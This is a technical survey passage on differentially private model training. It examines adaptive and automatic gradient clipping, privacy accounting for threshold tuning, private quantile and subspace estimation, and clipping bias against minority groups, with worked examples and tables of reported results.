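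Adapting to raw values from an earlier batch is unsafe because two datasets can produce the same noisy outputs from different raw values. Suppose the server in the example with 101 updates clips at the previous round's raw median. The client with the deciding update took part in that round but sits out this one, leaving 50 updates of length 1 and 50 of length 10. The threshold is now 10 and the sum is 550, whereas without the client in the earlier round the threshold would be 1 and the sum 100, so the client changes the sum by 450 in a round it did not join.

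### When the noise multiplier changes too

Choosing C from earlier noisy outputs does not affect the accountant's calculation, but choosing σ this way makes each step's privacy loss depend on those outputs. The total added up after training would then vary with the private data, whereas a guarantee needs a limit fixed in advance.

Feldman and Zrnic's privacy filter also solves this problem. It stops training before any step that would exceed the single privacy budget for the whole run.

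Suppose every record takes part in every step. A step with noise multiplier σ has a Rényi divergence of α/(2σ²), where α is a parameter fixed in advance. The budget is 0.125α, which is enough for 100 steps at σ = 20. With a suitable α, this budget gives ε of about 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. After 50 steps, the noise seems too high from the noisy outputs, so the programmer halves σ to 10. Each step now uses four times as much of the budget, and the filter allows only 12 more. The ε of 2.5 still holds, even though the number of steps was not known at the start.

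### Rescaling each gradient by its own length

Bu and colleagues' automatic clipping uses the third condition. It replaces each gradient g with

g / (‖g‖ + r),

where r is a small constant, 0.01 by default. The result has length ‖g‖/(‖g‖ + r), which is always below 1. The code then adds noise with standard deviation σ, as DP-SGD does when C = 1.

With r = 0, every non-zero gradient would have length 1, which could discard useful information. For example, if two records have gradients 3 and −1, the true sum is 2, but the normalised gradients sum to 0. A positive r keeps the longer gradient slightly longer after normalisation, so the sum stays above zero.

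The formula needs no threshold. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the whole noisy sum by C would have the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by C. In Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, C would cancel out.

However, automatic clipping greatly enlarges very short gradients. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping*, found that these gradients often point almost at right angles to the batch average, or even against it, so enlarging them distorts the update. Their method, DP-PSAC, uses

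C · g / (‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)).

The second term in the denominator is always positive, so the result is shorter than C. For a very short gradient, that term is close to 1, so the formula approximately multiplies the gradient by C. The table shows the length of the result under each method, with C = 1 and r = 0.01.

| Original length | Ordinary clipping | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
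| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

Neither formula depends on any other record, so both have the same sensitivity as ordinary clipping. Their effect on accuracy is less certain. Bu and colleagues reported small but statistically significant gains on image tasks, such as a rise from 86.04% to 86.36% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. When Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the test, they got 86.65% with ordinary clipping and 86.72% with automatic clipping, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearer advantage is that there is one fewer setting to tune.

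Other methods that use only one record at a time have improved accuracy much more. One makes several altered copies of each image, averages their gradients and clips the average. All the copies come from the same record, so the record still contributes at most C. In Bao and Bindschaedler's tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, this method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8%.

A related technique, Mixup, trains on blends of images. If it blends different people's images, one record can influence several clipped gradients, so the bound of C no longer holds. DP-Mix, a private version, avoids this by blending altered copies of the same image. It reached 78.5% in the same tests.

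### Limiting each record is not enough

A method can limit every record's contribution to C and still break the rule. For example, Bu and colleagues ask which scaling would bring the clipped sum closest to the direction of the true sum. By their measure, the best choice is to scale every gradient to length C and drop those that point away from the batch's sum. They note that this violates differential privacy, because it uses other records' gradients to decide whether to drop each one.

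Suppose C = 1 and all gradients lie along one line. A batch has 50 gradients of 1, 50 of −1 and one of −0.5. The raw sum is −0.5, so the method keeps the 51 negative gradients, scales each to −1 and gets −51. Adding a record with a gradient of 1 makes the raw sum 0.5, so the method keeps the 51 positive gradients and gets 51. This one record changes the result by 102, although each record contributes at most 1 in absolute value.

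*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with the same weakness. Some companies let customers use the outputs of a model's hidden layers. These outputs can reveal whether a record was in the training data, and deeper layers usually reveal more. The method therefore uses a weight for each layer to shrink the gradients of the riskier layers, so that the same noise hides them better.

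Each weight has two parts. The first, which is safe, measures how well an attack works on that layer of a similar model trained on public data. The second is an average over the private batch, in which each record contributes the length of its gradient in that layer divided by the length of its whole gradient after clipping. The code scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1, then uses them to set how much of each record's clipped length goes to each layer.

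The weights are computed from the public estimates and the raw gradients of everyone in the batch, so one record can change the weights applied to all the others. Limiting each record's contribution to length C is therefore not enough to give the sum sensitivity C. Meng and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this limit that the sum has sensitivity C, and they argue that the weights cause no extra privacy loss because they come only from the gradients and the public estimates.

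Suppose a model has two layers with equal risk, and a batch has 100 identical gradients of length C, split equally between the layers. Each layer has a weight of 0.71, and the sum has length 71C in each layer. Now suppose we add a record whose gradient is 100,000C long and lies entirely in the first layer, in the same direction as the others there. It pushes the first weight almost to 1 and the second almost to 0. The sum becomes 101C in the first layer and almost nothing in the second, a total change of about 77C.

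Meng and colleagues' experiments would not have revealed this, because they measured the average success of attacks on ordinary images, whereas the calculation uses one extreme record. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of attacks on the most exposed layer fell from 69.8% with ordinary DP-SGD to 67.9% with their method. The method could meet the rule by computing the second part of the weights from public data as well, or from earlier noisy gradients.

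### Bounds computed from released weights

The second condition allows the noise to follow the model as it changes. Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, limit the model's weights instead of clipping each record's gradient. Their method relies on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change. For the weights of one layer, the gradient from a single record has length at most

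τ × (product of the norms of the later layers) × (length of the layer's input),

where τ limits the steepness of the loss, and a layer's norm is the most its weights can stretch a vector. After each update, the code scales down any layer whose norm is above a fixed limit.

Suppose τ = 1 and the two later layers have norms 2 and 0.5. The gradient is then at most as long as the layer's input. If training reduces the first norm from 2 to 0.8, the bound falls to 0.4 times the input's length, and the code can add 60% less noise. This reduction is safe because the weights come from earlier noisy updates, so anyone who saw those updates could calculate the same bound.

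Barczewski and Ramon's algorithm divides each layer's summed gradient by the length of the longest input to that layer in the current batch. That length comes from the private records, so dividing by it breaks the rule in the same way as dividing by a threshold computed from the batch.

Suppose 100 records have inputs of length 1 and gradients of length Δ in the same direction, where Δ is the bound for an input of length 1. The scaled sum is 100Δ. Adding a record with an input of length 100 and a gradient of length 100Δ in that direction makes the code divide every gradient by 100. The old gradients now sum to Δ and the new one adds Δ, for a total of 2Δ. The sum has changed by 98Δ, but the noise is scaled for a change of Δ.

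Enforcing a public limit on the length of each record's input separately would restore the guarantee, but it might reduce accuracy. Barczewski and Ramon say that an earlier method with such a limit could not get competitive results, and that their own scaling makes high accuracy possible. They report better accuracy than DP-SGD on all seven tabular datasets they tested, including a rise from 76.3% to 81.9% in predicting which students drop out. Those comparisons rely on an ε that the algorithm does not guarantee, so they do not show how well a corrected version would perform.

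### Choosing a threshold over repeated runs

Private data can also influence C between training runs. Suppose an analyst trains with ten different thresholds, keeps the most accurate model and reports only that run's ε. Each run may satisfy the rule, but the reported ε doesn't account for the other nine runs, which also influenced her choice.

Reporting only the best of ten runs can raise ε tenfold. Suppose a single run gives a poor model with probability 47.5% on one dataset and 52.5% on its neighbour, and a good model otherwise. These probabilities satisfy ε of about 0.1. The best of ten runs is poor only if all ten are poor, which has probability 0.06% on the first dataset and 0.16% on the second. The ratio between these is about 2.7, which raises ε to 1.

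Papernot and Steinke (2022), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy*, analyse a cheaper method that makes the number of runs random. In one version, the analyst picks a random threshold from a fixed list for each run, and after each run stops with probability γ. She then publishes only the best model. If ties are impossible, the probability density of publishing a particular model y is

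γ · p(y) / (γ + (1 − γ) · b(y))²,

where p(y) is the density of y in a single run and b(y) is the probability that a single run gives something better. If each run satisfies ε with δ = 0, moving to a neighbouring dataset changes p(y) by a factor of at most e^ε. The bracket also changes by at most e^ε, and squaring it doubles the exponent. The published model therefore satisfies 3ε, however many runs the analyst expects to make.

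DP-SGD has a positive δ, so Papernot and Steinke extend this kind of result to the Rényi divergences that many accountants use. The analyst must also protect the scores used to compare the models, either by computing them on public data or by adding noise to any score computed from private records and including its privacy loss in the total.

Researchers often leave the search over settings out of their privacy accounting. Bao and Bindschaedler found that only three of the 11 papers they examined included it. Barczewski and Ramon acknowledge leaving it out and describe the potential privacy loss as small. That may be true of the choice of threshold itself, since picking one of ten values reveals at most 3.3 bits about the entire dataset. But publishing the winning model also reveals something about its noise, because a run with unlucky noise was less likely to win.

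Choosing the best random seed creates the same problem. In Bao and Bindschaedler's 500 runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6% depending only on the seed, so there is an incentive to select one. They point out that the guarantee needs a truly random seed. An adversary who knows the seed, or can repeat the method used to choose it, can recreate the noise and subtract it.

The analyst can avoid the privacy loss from tuning by using public data, which meets the first condition. Automatic clipping also makes the search smaller by removing the clipping threshold C. Bu and colleagues estimate that this cut their search to a fifth of its size, but they still had to tune the learning rate.

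## How can a clipping threshold be estimated privately, and at what cost?

Automatic clipping removes the threshold. Training code that keeps a threshold can still adapt it to the gradients, as long as the code measures gradient norms through a noisy query and includes that query in the privacy accounting.

*Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018) sets each threshold from a noisy average of the gradient lengths in the previous batch. One very long gradient could move that average without limit, so the method caps each length at twice the previous noisy average. In one test, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.5%, even though measuring the lengths used some of the privacy budget and so required more noise in the gradients.

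Andrew and colleagues avoid the extra cap by having each user in the round send one bit along with a clipped update, whereas Geyer and colleagues' server took the raw median of the updates. The bit is 1 if the original update was within the current threshold and 0 if it was longer. The server sums the bits, adds Gaussian noise to the total and uses the result to adjust the threshold for the next round.

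### From a quantile to an update rule

Let γ be the fraction of updates that should fall within the threshold C, so that γ = 0.5 aims for the median. For one update of length X, the *quantile loss* is

ℓ(C; X) = (1 − γ)(C − X) if X ≤ C, and γ(X − C) if X > C.

As C increases, this loss rises at the rate 1 − γ if the update is within the threshold and falls at the rate γ if it is longer. If a fraction b̄ of the updates are within the threshold, the average slope is

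(1 − γ)b̄ − γ(1 − b̄) = b̄ − γ.

The slope is zero when b̄ = γ, so the loss is lowest at the γ quantile. Gradient descent on this loss needs only the fraction b̄, which is why one bit per user is enough.

Ordinary gradient descent would change C by at most 0.1 per round with a step size of η = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. Going from 0.1 to 16 would take at least 159 rounds. Andrew and colleagues therefore multiply instead:

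C_next = C · exp(−η(b̃ − γ)),

where b̃ is the noisy fraction. If every update is too long, C grows by about 10% per round and reaches 16 in about 51 rounds. If 80% of the updates are within the threshold, C falls by about 6%. They start at 0.1 because a low threshold soon grows, whereas a high one adds a lot of noise in the early rounds.

With 100 users expected per round, one bit can change the fraction by at most 0.01 and the next threshold by about 0.2%. By contrast, in the earlier example with 101 updates, removing one client changed the raw median from 10 to 1.

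Because of the one-round delay, the current threshold comes only from earlier noisy counts, so the ordinary proof still applies.

### What the bit costs

Each round releases two noisy quantities: the sum of the clipped updates, with noise of standard deviation z_Δ · C, and the count, with noise of standard deviation σ_b. Dividing the first by z_Δ · C and the second by σ_b gives both noises a standard deviation of 1. Each user then contributes one longer vector, of length at most √(z_Δ⁻² + σ_b⁻²). The two releases therefore cost as much privacy as one Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier

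z = (z_Δ⁻² + σ_b⁻²)^(−1/2).

Andrew and colleagues reduce the cost by shifting the bits from 0 and 1 to −½ and ½, which halves the most that one user can add to the count. The server undoes the shift after adding noise. To keep an overall noise multiplier of z, the updates then need

z_Δ = (z⁻² − (2σ_b)⁻²)^(−1/2).

The recommended σ_b is a twentieth of the expected number of users, or 5 in a round of 100. For z = 1, this gives z_Δ = (1 − 1/100)^(−1/2) ≈ 1.005, so the updates need 0.5% more noise, compared with 2% more without the shift. In about 95% of rounds, the noise changes the measured fraction by less than 0.1, which changes the next threshold by no more than 2%.

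Estimating the clipping threshold privately requires a larger increase in noise when rounds are small or the noise level is high. The updates need 15% more noise with 20 users and z = 1, and 9% more with 100 users and z = 4.

The shift has to be in the code as well as the formula. Andrew and colleagues' printed algorithm sums unshifted 0s and 1s but sets the noise for shifted bits. Under add/remove privacy, a new user can then change the count by 1, so copying the algorithm literally would give a noise multiplier of 0.985 instead of the 1 used in the privacy accounting. The divisor in the fraction must also be a public constant, for the same reason as in Opacus.

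### The six-task experiment

Andrew and colleagues tested the rule on six federated learning tasks with 100 users per round. For each task, they found the highest noise multiplier, among the few they tried, that kept performance within 5% of the noiseless result. At that noise level, they compared the median rule with the best of five fixed thresholds. The last column gives their estimate of how many users per round each task would need for ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁹, if a million people took part.

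| Task | Noise multiplier | Median rule | Best fixed threshold | Users per round for ε = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.03 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 2,350 |
| EMNIST characters | 0.10 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 573 |
| EMNIST autoencoder (error, lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 2,290 |
| Shakespeare text | 0.10 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 570 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 0.01 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 8,550 |
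| Stack Overflow, logistic regression | 0.01 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 8,550 |

The median rule matched the best fixed threshold on five tasks without a search. The exception was a task that needs very heavy clipping. On that task, a fixed threshold of 16 scored 55.1 on the validation data, and the next threshold tried, 27.3, scored 51.8.

These runs had almost no privacy protection because their noise multiplier was 0.1 or less. Andrew and colleagues argue that the results carry over to larger scales because increasing the number of users and the noise by the same factor leaves the noise in the average unchanged. This is correct about the noise, but the experiment did not test the rule at the scale where the guarantee would be useful.

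### A threshold for every layer

Ordinary clipping uses the length of a record's whole gradient, which can be computed only after working back through every layer of the network. Clipping each layer separately lets the software discard each record's gradient as it goes. He, Li and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 this way in *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, and training was less than 15% slower than non-private training.

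Fixed thresholds work badly when each layer's gradient is clipped separately. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, they gave 67.8% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for a single threshold on the whole gradient. He et al. found that the gradients of layers near the input grow during training, so a threshold that suits a layer early on may not suit it later.

They therefore give each layer its own noisy count. With K layers, a record contributes K bits of ±½, which together have length √K/2. If σ is the noise multiplier without any counts, the gradients now need

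σ_new = (σ⁻² − K/(2σ_b)²)^(−1/2),

and the counts use a share r = Kσ²/(4σ_b²) of the privacy budget, measured in Rényi divergence. Andrew and colleagues' example with K = 1, σ = 1 and σ_b = 5 has a share of 1%.

For a given share, extra layers make each count less accurate but do not increase the noise on the gradients. At σ = 1 and a share of 1%, σ_b has to be 5√K with K layers, or 50 with 100 layers. In a batch of 1,000 records, each layer's fraction would have a typical error of 0.05.

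He et al. used 1% of the privacy budget to estimate thresholds on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive thresholds did as well as a single one. They used 10% when fine-tuning models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and got results comparable to earlier private methods. Their algorithm also sums plain bits, so at a 10% share, implementing it as printed would reduce the noise multiplier by about 12% under add/remove privacy.

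### Measuring more than one bit

A count at one threshold shows whether to raise or lower the threshold, but not by how much. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a noisy histogram of the gradient lengths at each step. Each record adds 1 to one bin, so the histogram has sensitivity 1 however many bins it has. Anything calculated from the noisy histogram is post-processing.

One version of DC-SGD reads a chosen percentile from the histogram. The other looks for the C with the lowest estimated error,

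σ²C²d/B² + average of max(‖g‖ − C, 0)²,

where d is the number of parameters and B the expected batch size. The first term is the error from noise, and the second is the error from clipping. With σ = 1, a million parameters, a batch of 256 and gradients that all have length 10, the best C is only about 0.6. The noise is so large in this case that it is better to shorten every gradient drastically.

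Both versions apply the new threshold at the next step instead of re-clipping the current batch. Wei and colleagues give a practical reason for this as well as a privacy one. Hardware often has to process large batches in small pieces, and re-clipping would require storing every raw gradient until the last piece was processed.

*Online Sensitivity Optimization in Differentially Private Learning* (Galli, Palamidessi and Cucinotta, 2023) treats the clipping threshold C as another parameter to train. Raising C slightly lengthens every clipped gradient and leaves the rest unchanged. The derivative of the batch sum with respect to C is therefore a sum of unit vectors, one for each clipped record, and has sensitivity 1. The code adds noise to this derivative and compares it with the noisy gradient at the next step. If the two point in broadly the same direction, a higher threshold would have reduced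 the loss, so the code raises C by 0.25%; otherwise, it lowers C by 0.25%.

This measurement has as many coordinates as the model. If the noise on the gradients increases by only 1%, the noise multiplier for the unit vectors must be about seven times the overall one, and this noise is added to every coordinate. Galli and colleagues found that using only the sign of the comparison made the rule more robust to this noise.

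*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distribution of gradient lengths without adding any noise beyond what DP-SGD already adds. That noise is enough for a gradient of length C, so a shorter gradient leaves some of the allowance unused. SlaClip uses the remainder to put information about a record's gradient length into a few extra coordinates, keeping the extended vector within length C. For example, a gradient of length 0.6C can have extra coordinates with a combined length of up to 0.8C, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After the usual noise is added, these coordinates still show roughly how the lengths are distributed.

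The sum still has sensitivity C, so, as Zou and colleagues state, the privacy loss is the same as for DP-SGD. However, the extra coordinates lengthen the contributions of records with short gradients, which reduces the additional protection those records get from ordinary DP-SGD. In the paper's main comparison, SlaClip had the best or second-best private accuracy in every setting.

The next table compares the costs at an overall noise multiplier of 1, with σ_b = 5 for Andrew and colleagues' method and DC-SGD's default histogram noise of 5.

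| Method | What one record adds to the measurement | Extra noise on gradients |
|---|---|---:|
| Andrew and colleagues | one bit | 0.5% |
| He and colleagues | one bit per layer | 0.5% to 5.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | a 1 in one histogram bin | 2.1% |
| Galli and colleagues | a unit vector, if clipped | 1% |
| Zou and colleagues | coordinates within the length limit C | none |

### Estimating a threshold once

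Some programmers want only one good threshold for the whole training run, as in Yu and colleagues' MNIST experiments. Three general tools can make this estimate private.

The *exponential mechanism* chooses an answer at random and favours better answers. To find a median, it gives every candidate threshold in a public range a rank error, which is the difference between n/2 and the number of lengths at or below the candidate. Adding a record changes the rank error by at most ½. Choosing a candidate with probability density proportional to

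exp(−ε · rank error)

therefore satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. On the 101 updates of length 1 and 10, it almost always returns a number spread evenly between 1 and 10, whether or not the deciding client takes part.

The estimate can be accurate while using little of the privacy budget. Suppose there are 10,000 records, the public range is 0 to 100, and the two middle gradient lengths are 0.001 apart. With ε = 0.1, the estimate is within about 160 ranks of the median 99% of the time. Adding this query to a training run with ε = 1.26 would bring the total to 1.36. Repeating it at each of 10,000 steps would use far too much of the privacy budget.

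*Smooth sensitivity*, which Nissim and colleagues introduced, adds noise based on

S(D) = max LS(D″) · e^(−βk), over all datasets D″,

where k is the number of records in which D″ differs from D. Distant datasets still count, but their local sensitivity shrinks with distance. Replacing one record changes k by at most 1 and so changes S by at most a factor of e^β, which makes it safe to scale noise to S. With Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε, setting β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)) gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

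For the earlier median of 101 incomes, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ give β ≈ 0.041. Replacing the 50 incomes above the median with $1 million would raise the local sensitivity to about $959,000. Even after the discount for 50 replacements, S would be at least $120,000, so the noise would be much larger than the answer. With 10,001 incomes, the same change would take 5,000 replacements, and the discount would make its effect on S negligible. Smooth sensitivity therefore suits large datasets with many values close to the median.

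*Propose-test-release*, which Dwork and Roth's textbook describes, starts with a guess that the local sensitivity is at most some number s.

1. Count how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded s.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this count, which has sensitivity 1.
3. If the noisy count is above ln(1/δ)/ε, release the answer with Laplace noise of scale s/ε. Otherwise, release nothing.

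The whole procedure is (2ε, δ)-differentially private. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noisy count must exceed 23 for the test to pass. In the first median counterexample, with 52 zeros and 49 large values, one replacement can make the local sensitivity jump from zero, so the test almost always fails. Failure is the correct outcome here, but the programmer then needs a public threshold to use instead.

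Andrew and colleagues' rule can run at every step because each count only has to move the threshold in roughly the right direction, not find the quantile in a single query. The rule also works without a public limit on the gradient lengths.

### Does adaptation save any tuning?

An adaptive rule replaces one setting with several: the target quantile, the step size, the starting threshold and the noise on the count. He et al. acknowledge this limitation. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) adds that methods based on gradient lengths can increase computing time and may be sensitive to the dataset and model type.

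The extra computing time is small. On a 22-million-parameter image model, Wei and colleagues measured a 4% increase for Andrew and colleagues' rule and about 10% for the error-minimising version of DC-SGD. Tuning the extra settings on private data matters more, because every trial uses part of the privacy budget.

Wei and colleagues trained this model on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2, both with and without counting the search toward ε. They tried ten fixed thresholds and 45 combinations of settings for Andrew and colleagues' rule, but did no tuning for the error-minimising DC-SGD.

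| Method | Accuracy, search counted | Accuracy, search not counted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed threshold | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Andrew and colleagues' rule | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| DC-SGD, minimising error | 43.9% | 44.1% |

DC-SGD's lead of more than ten points comes almost entirely from skipping the search, since the methods perform nearly equally when the search's privacy loss isn't counted. Andrew and colleagues' rule did poorly partly because Wei and colleagues searched over its quantiles and step sizes. Andrew and colleagues suggest the median as a default and kept the step size at 0.2 throughout, so using those defaults would require one run instead of 45.

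Galli and colleagues also set a single budget for each whole search, and tried five targets for the quantile rule. In their finest search on MNIST at ε = 3, the quantile rule reached 85.5%, compared with 86.8% for fixed thresholds and 90.7% for their learned threshold. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, every run with the quantile rule diverged. They suspect the best threshold was so low that even the smallest target, the 10% quantile, caused large swings in C.

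### Bias, and thresholds that ignore minorities

A clipping threshold that follows a quantile can also lead training to the wrong answer. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, give the example of estimating the mean of a dataset in which 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 1, so the correct answer is 0.4.

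At an estimate of 0.4, the zeros have gradients of length 0.4 and the ones, which are the minority, have gradients of length 0.6 in the opposite direction. Without clipping, the two groups balance, because each has a total pull of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But the median length is 0.4, so median clipping shortens the ones' gradients to 0.4 and reduces their total pull to 0.16. The estimate then falls towards 0. As it falls, the zeros' gradients get shorter, which lowers the median and tightens the clipping further. The estimate ends at 0, the same value it would have if the data contained no ones.

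Shulgin and Richtárik show that clipping at any fixed quantile below 100% can leave a bias that no choice of learning rate removes. This bias does not come from added noise, so a larger privacy budget would not reduce it. Fixed thresholds can have a similar bias, so this is not a reason to prefer them. In theory, the bias disappears if training gradually clips fewer gradients. When the gradients have bounded variance, their schedule shrinks the clipped fraction in proportion to t^(−1/3) after t steps, and the learning rate in proportion to t^(−2/3).

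Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, instead replace the sharp cut-off of ordinary clipping with a smooth one. They multiply each gradient g by tanh(C/‖g‖), which keeps its length below C. With C = 1, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 shrink to 0.79 and 0.82, where ordinary clipping would shorten both to 1. On medical and income data, they report gaps between groups up to 48% smaller than with ordinary adaptive clipping.

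The smooth formula barely distinguishes between very long gradients. It rescales gradients of length 20 and 1,000 to lengths of 0.999 and 1.000, although Soleymani and colleagues criticise ordinary clipping for giving them the same length. The formula also doesn't stop the threshold from shrinking, and on the 60/40 data with median clipping, the estimate would still fall to 0. Their printed algorithm also has a privacy problem because it divides both the gradients and the count by the actual batch size.

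Zhao and colleagues solve this by updating the threshold C as usual but never letting it fall below a chosen lower bound. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, since it only processes a threshold that is already private. The bound has to be high enough to be useful. In the 60/40 example, a lower bound of 0.6 gives the correct mean of 0.4, while a bound of 0.3 stops the estimate at 0.2.

On Fashion-MNIST and a version of MNIST with about a tenth of the usual number of 8s, bounded adaptive clipping improved accuracy on the worst-performing class. On average, that accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher than with unbounded adaptive clipping and more than 5 points higher than with a fixed threshold. On two census datasets, a fixed threshold did about as well as bounded adaptive clipping.

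The unbounded rule in these tests clips more aggressively than Andrew and colleagues' default. It adjusts C toward 40% of the median gradient length, so that half of the gradients are longer than 2.5C. The comparison may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary median clipping. The bounded rule also requires choosing a lower bound. When Zhao and colleagues included the privacy loss from searching for this bound, the bounded rule usually kept its advantage on the worst-performing image class, but its benefits on the census data were less consistent at very small total values of ε.

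## How can a projection or rescaling of gradients be obtained privately?

A clipping threshold is a single number, so one noisy bit per record is enough to track it. A projection onto k directions in a model with d parameters has k × d entries, and a full matrix for rescaling gradients has d². Measuring that many numbers privately takes far more noise. Most methods therefore use public data, random directions or gradients that already contain noise, rather than making a new measurement.

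### Taking the directions from public data

At each step, Zhou and colleagues' projected DP-SGD does the following.

1. Compute the gradients of a small public dataset at the current parameters, average the matrices ggᵀ, and take the top k eigenvectors as the columns of V.
2. Clip and average the private gradients, and add Gaussian noise to all d coordinates, as DP-SGD does.
3. Multiply the noisy gradient by VVᵀ.
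4. Update the model with the result.

Only step 2 uses the private records, so the projection is post-processing and the accountant's ε for DP-SGD still holds. With 25,000 parameters and k = 50, roughly the sizes in the MNIST experiments, projecting reduces the norm of the noise by a factor of about 22.

AdaMix, a method by Golatkar and colleagues, adds noise after projecting the gradients. It trains only the last layer of an image classifier, whose gradient is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per class. The code takes the SVD of the total public gradient, clips each private gradient at the 90th percentile of the public gradient lengths, projects it and adds noise to the projected coordinates.

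The two orders give the same result. Write g for the sum of the clipped private gradients and b for the noise. Then

Vᵀ(g + b) = Vᵀg + Vᵀb.

Because the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, Vᵀb is Gaussian noise with the original standard deviation in each of the k coordinates. Adding noise to the k projected coordinates therefore produces the same distribution as adding it to all d coordinates and then projecting.

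Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 private images for training and 100 public images from the same dataset. Projected DP-SGD beat ordinary DP-SGD at ε up to 0.42 on MNIST and up to 0.72 on Fashion-MNIST, but ordinary DP-SGD did better at larger ε. The projection discards any part of the gradient outside the subspace, and the resulting error does not shrink when less noise is added.

Their error bound for neural networks has one term for the noise, which grows with k instead of d, and another for the error in the subspace. The second term shrinks as the public dataset grows, but it also depends on the gap between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues. If that gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4) over t steps, the public dataset has to grow in proportion to the private one. With that much public data, the private data may no longer be needed.

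### When the public data match poorly

Public images from the same dataset as the private ones are the best case. *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* compared public datasets for training on a private collection of chest X-rays, scoring models by AUC, where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary DP-SGD reached 64.9%. Using public gradients from the same collection raised the score to 69.0%, and using those from another chest X-ray collection raised it to 66.6%. With CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, the score fell to 48.8%, even though the training method kept the part of each gradient outside the public subspace, clipping it and adding noise to it separately.

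A poorly matched public dataset reduces accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee, but choosing the dataset can weaken it. The paper proposes comparing the top subspaces of public and private gradients and picking the dataset whose subspace is closest, which requires an SVD of one raw private batch. According to the paper, this step is not private, but the leak is probably about as small as that from ordinary tuning.

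One record may not change which public dataset is chosen for most private datasets, but it could for some. With projected DP-SGD, every update lies in the chosen dataset's subspace. Both subspaces are public, so the first update would reveal the choice and δ would have to be 1. The paper also gives a version that avoids this problem by computing the private subspace with differential privacy.

AdaMix benefits from public data, but mostly not through the projection. On a set of indoor scenes with five public images per class, training on the public images alone gave an error of 43.6%. At ε = 3, treating all the images as private gave 43.0%, and AdaMix gave 33.0%. When Golatkar and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that starting from a model trained on public images mattered more than the adaptive threshold or the projection. AdaMix also improved on training with public images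 alone when one of the two sets, public or private, contained photographs and the other contained paintings.

### Measuring the subspace with added noise

Without public data, the code can compute the projection or rescaling from a separate noisy measurement of the private gradients. One method computes the d × d matrix A = Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ, adds Gaussian noise to its entries and takes the top k eigenvectors. Tsfadia recounts that this method is older than differential privacy. Dwork, Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang analysed its accuracy in *Analyze Gauss* (2014).

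Adding a record with gradient g changes A by ggᵀ, whose entries, treated as one long vector, have Euclidean norm ‖g‖². Clipping gradients to norm C therefore gives A a sensitivity of C², and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC² to each entry makes the release a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ. Computing the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

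The noise makes the directions hard to find. If n gradients of length C are spread evenly over k directions, each direction has an eigenvalue of nC²/k. By random matrix theory, a direction cannot be distinguished from the noise if its eigenvalue is below about σC²√d. Detecting any of the directions therefore requires more than about σk√d records.

The next table lists the smallest number of records and the size of the matrix for σ = 5 and k = 10. At this σ, one measurement uses ε = 0.9 at a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

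| Parameters | Records needed | Entries in the matrix |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 25 million |
| 130,000 | 18,000 | 17 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.6 million | 10¹⁸ |

This is feasible for the last layer of a classifier, but a large model would need too much memory even if there were enough records. A batch of 600 is too small for any of these models, so each measurement has to use most or all of the dataset. Repeating the measurement as the gradients change uses more of the privacy budget each time.

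*Analyze Gauss* proves that any private method that works on all datasets needs roughly k√d records to find an accurate k-dimensional subspace. Some datasets are easier, and Tsfadia measures how easy by the ratio γ = s_{k+1}/s_k between neighbouring singular values. If γ is close to zero, the gradients lie almost entirely in k directions.

Tsfadia's method splits the records into small groups, finds each group's top subspace without noise and combines the results privately. One record affects only one group, and when the groups agree closely, combining them takes little noise. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε and δ, the bounds on the number of records are

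enough: k + γ²k³d

necessary: γk√d.

For small k, the number of records can stay independent of d only if γ is at most about 1/√d. In a model with a million parameters, the (k+1)th singular value must be at most about a thousandth of the kth. With k = 10 and that ratio, the first bound is about 1,000 records and the second is 10. The first bound stops applying once γ exceeds roughly 0.002.

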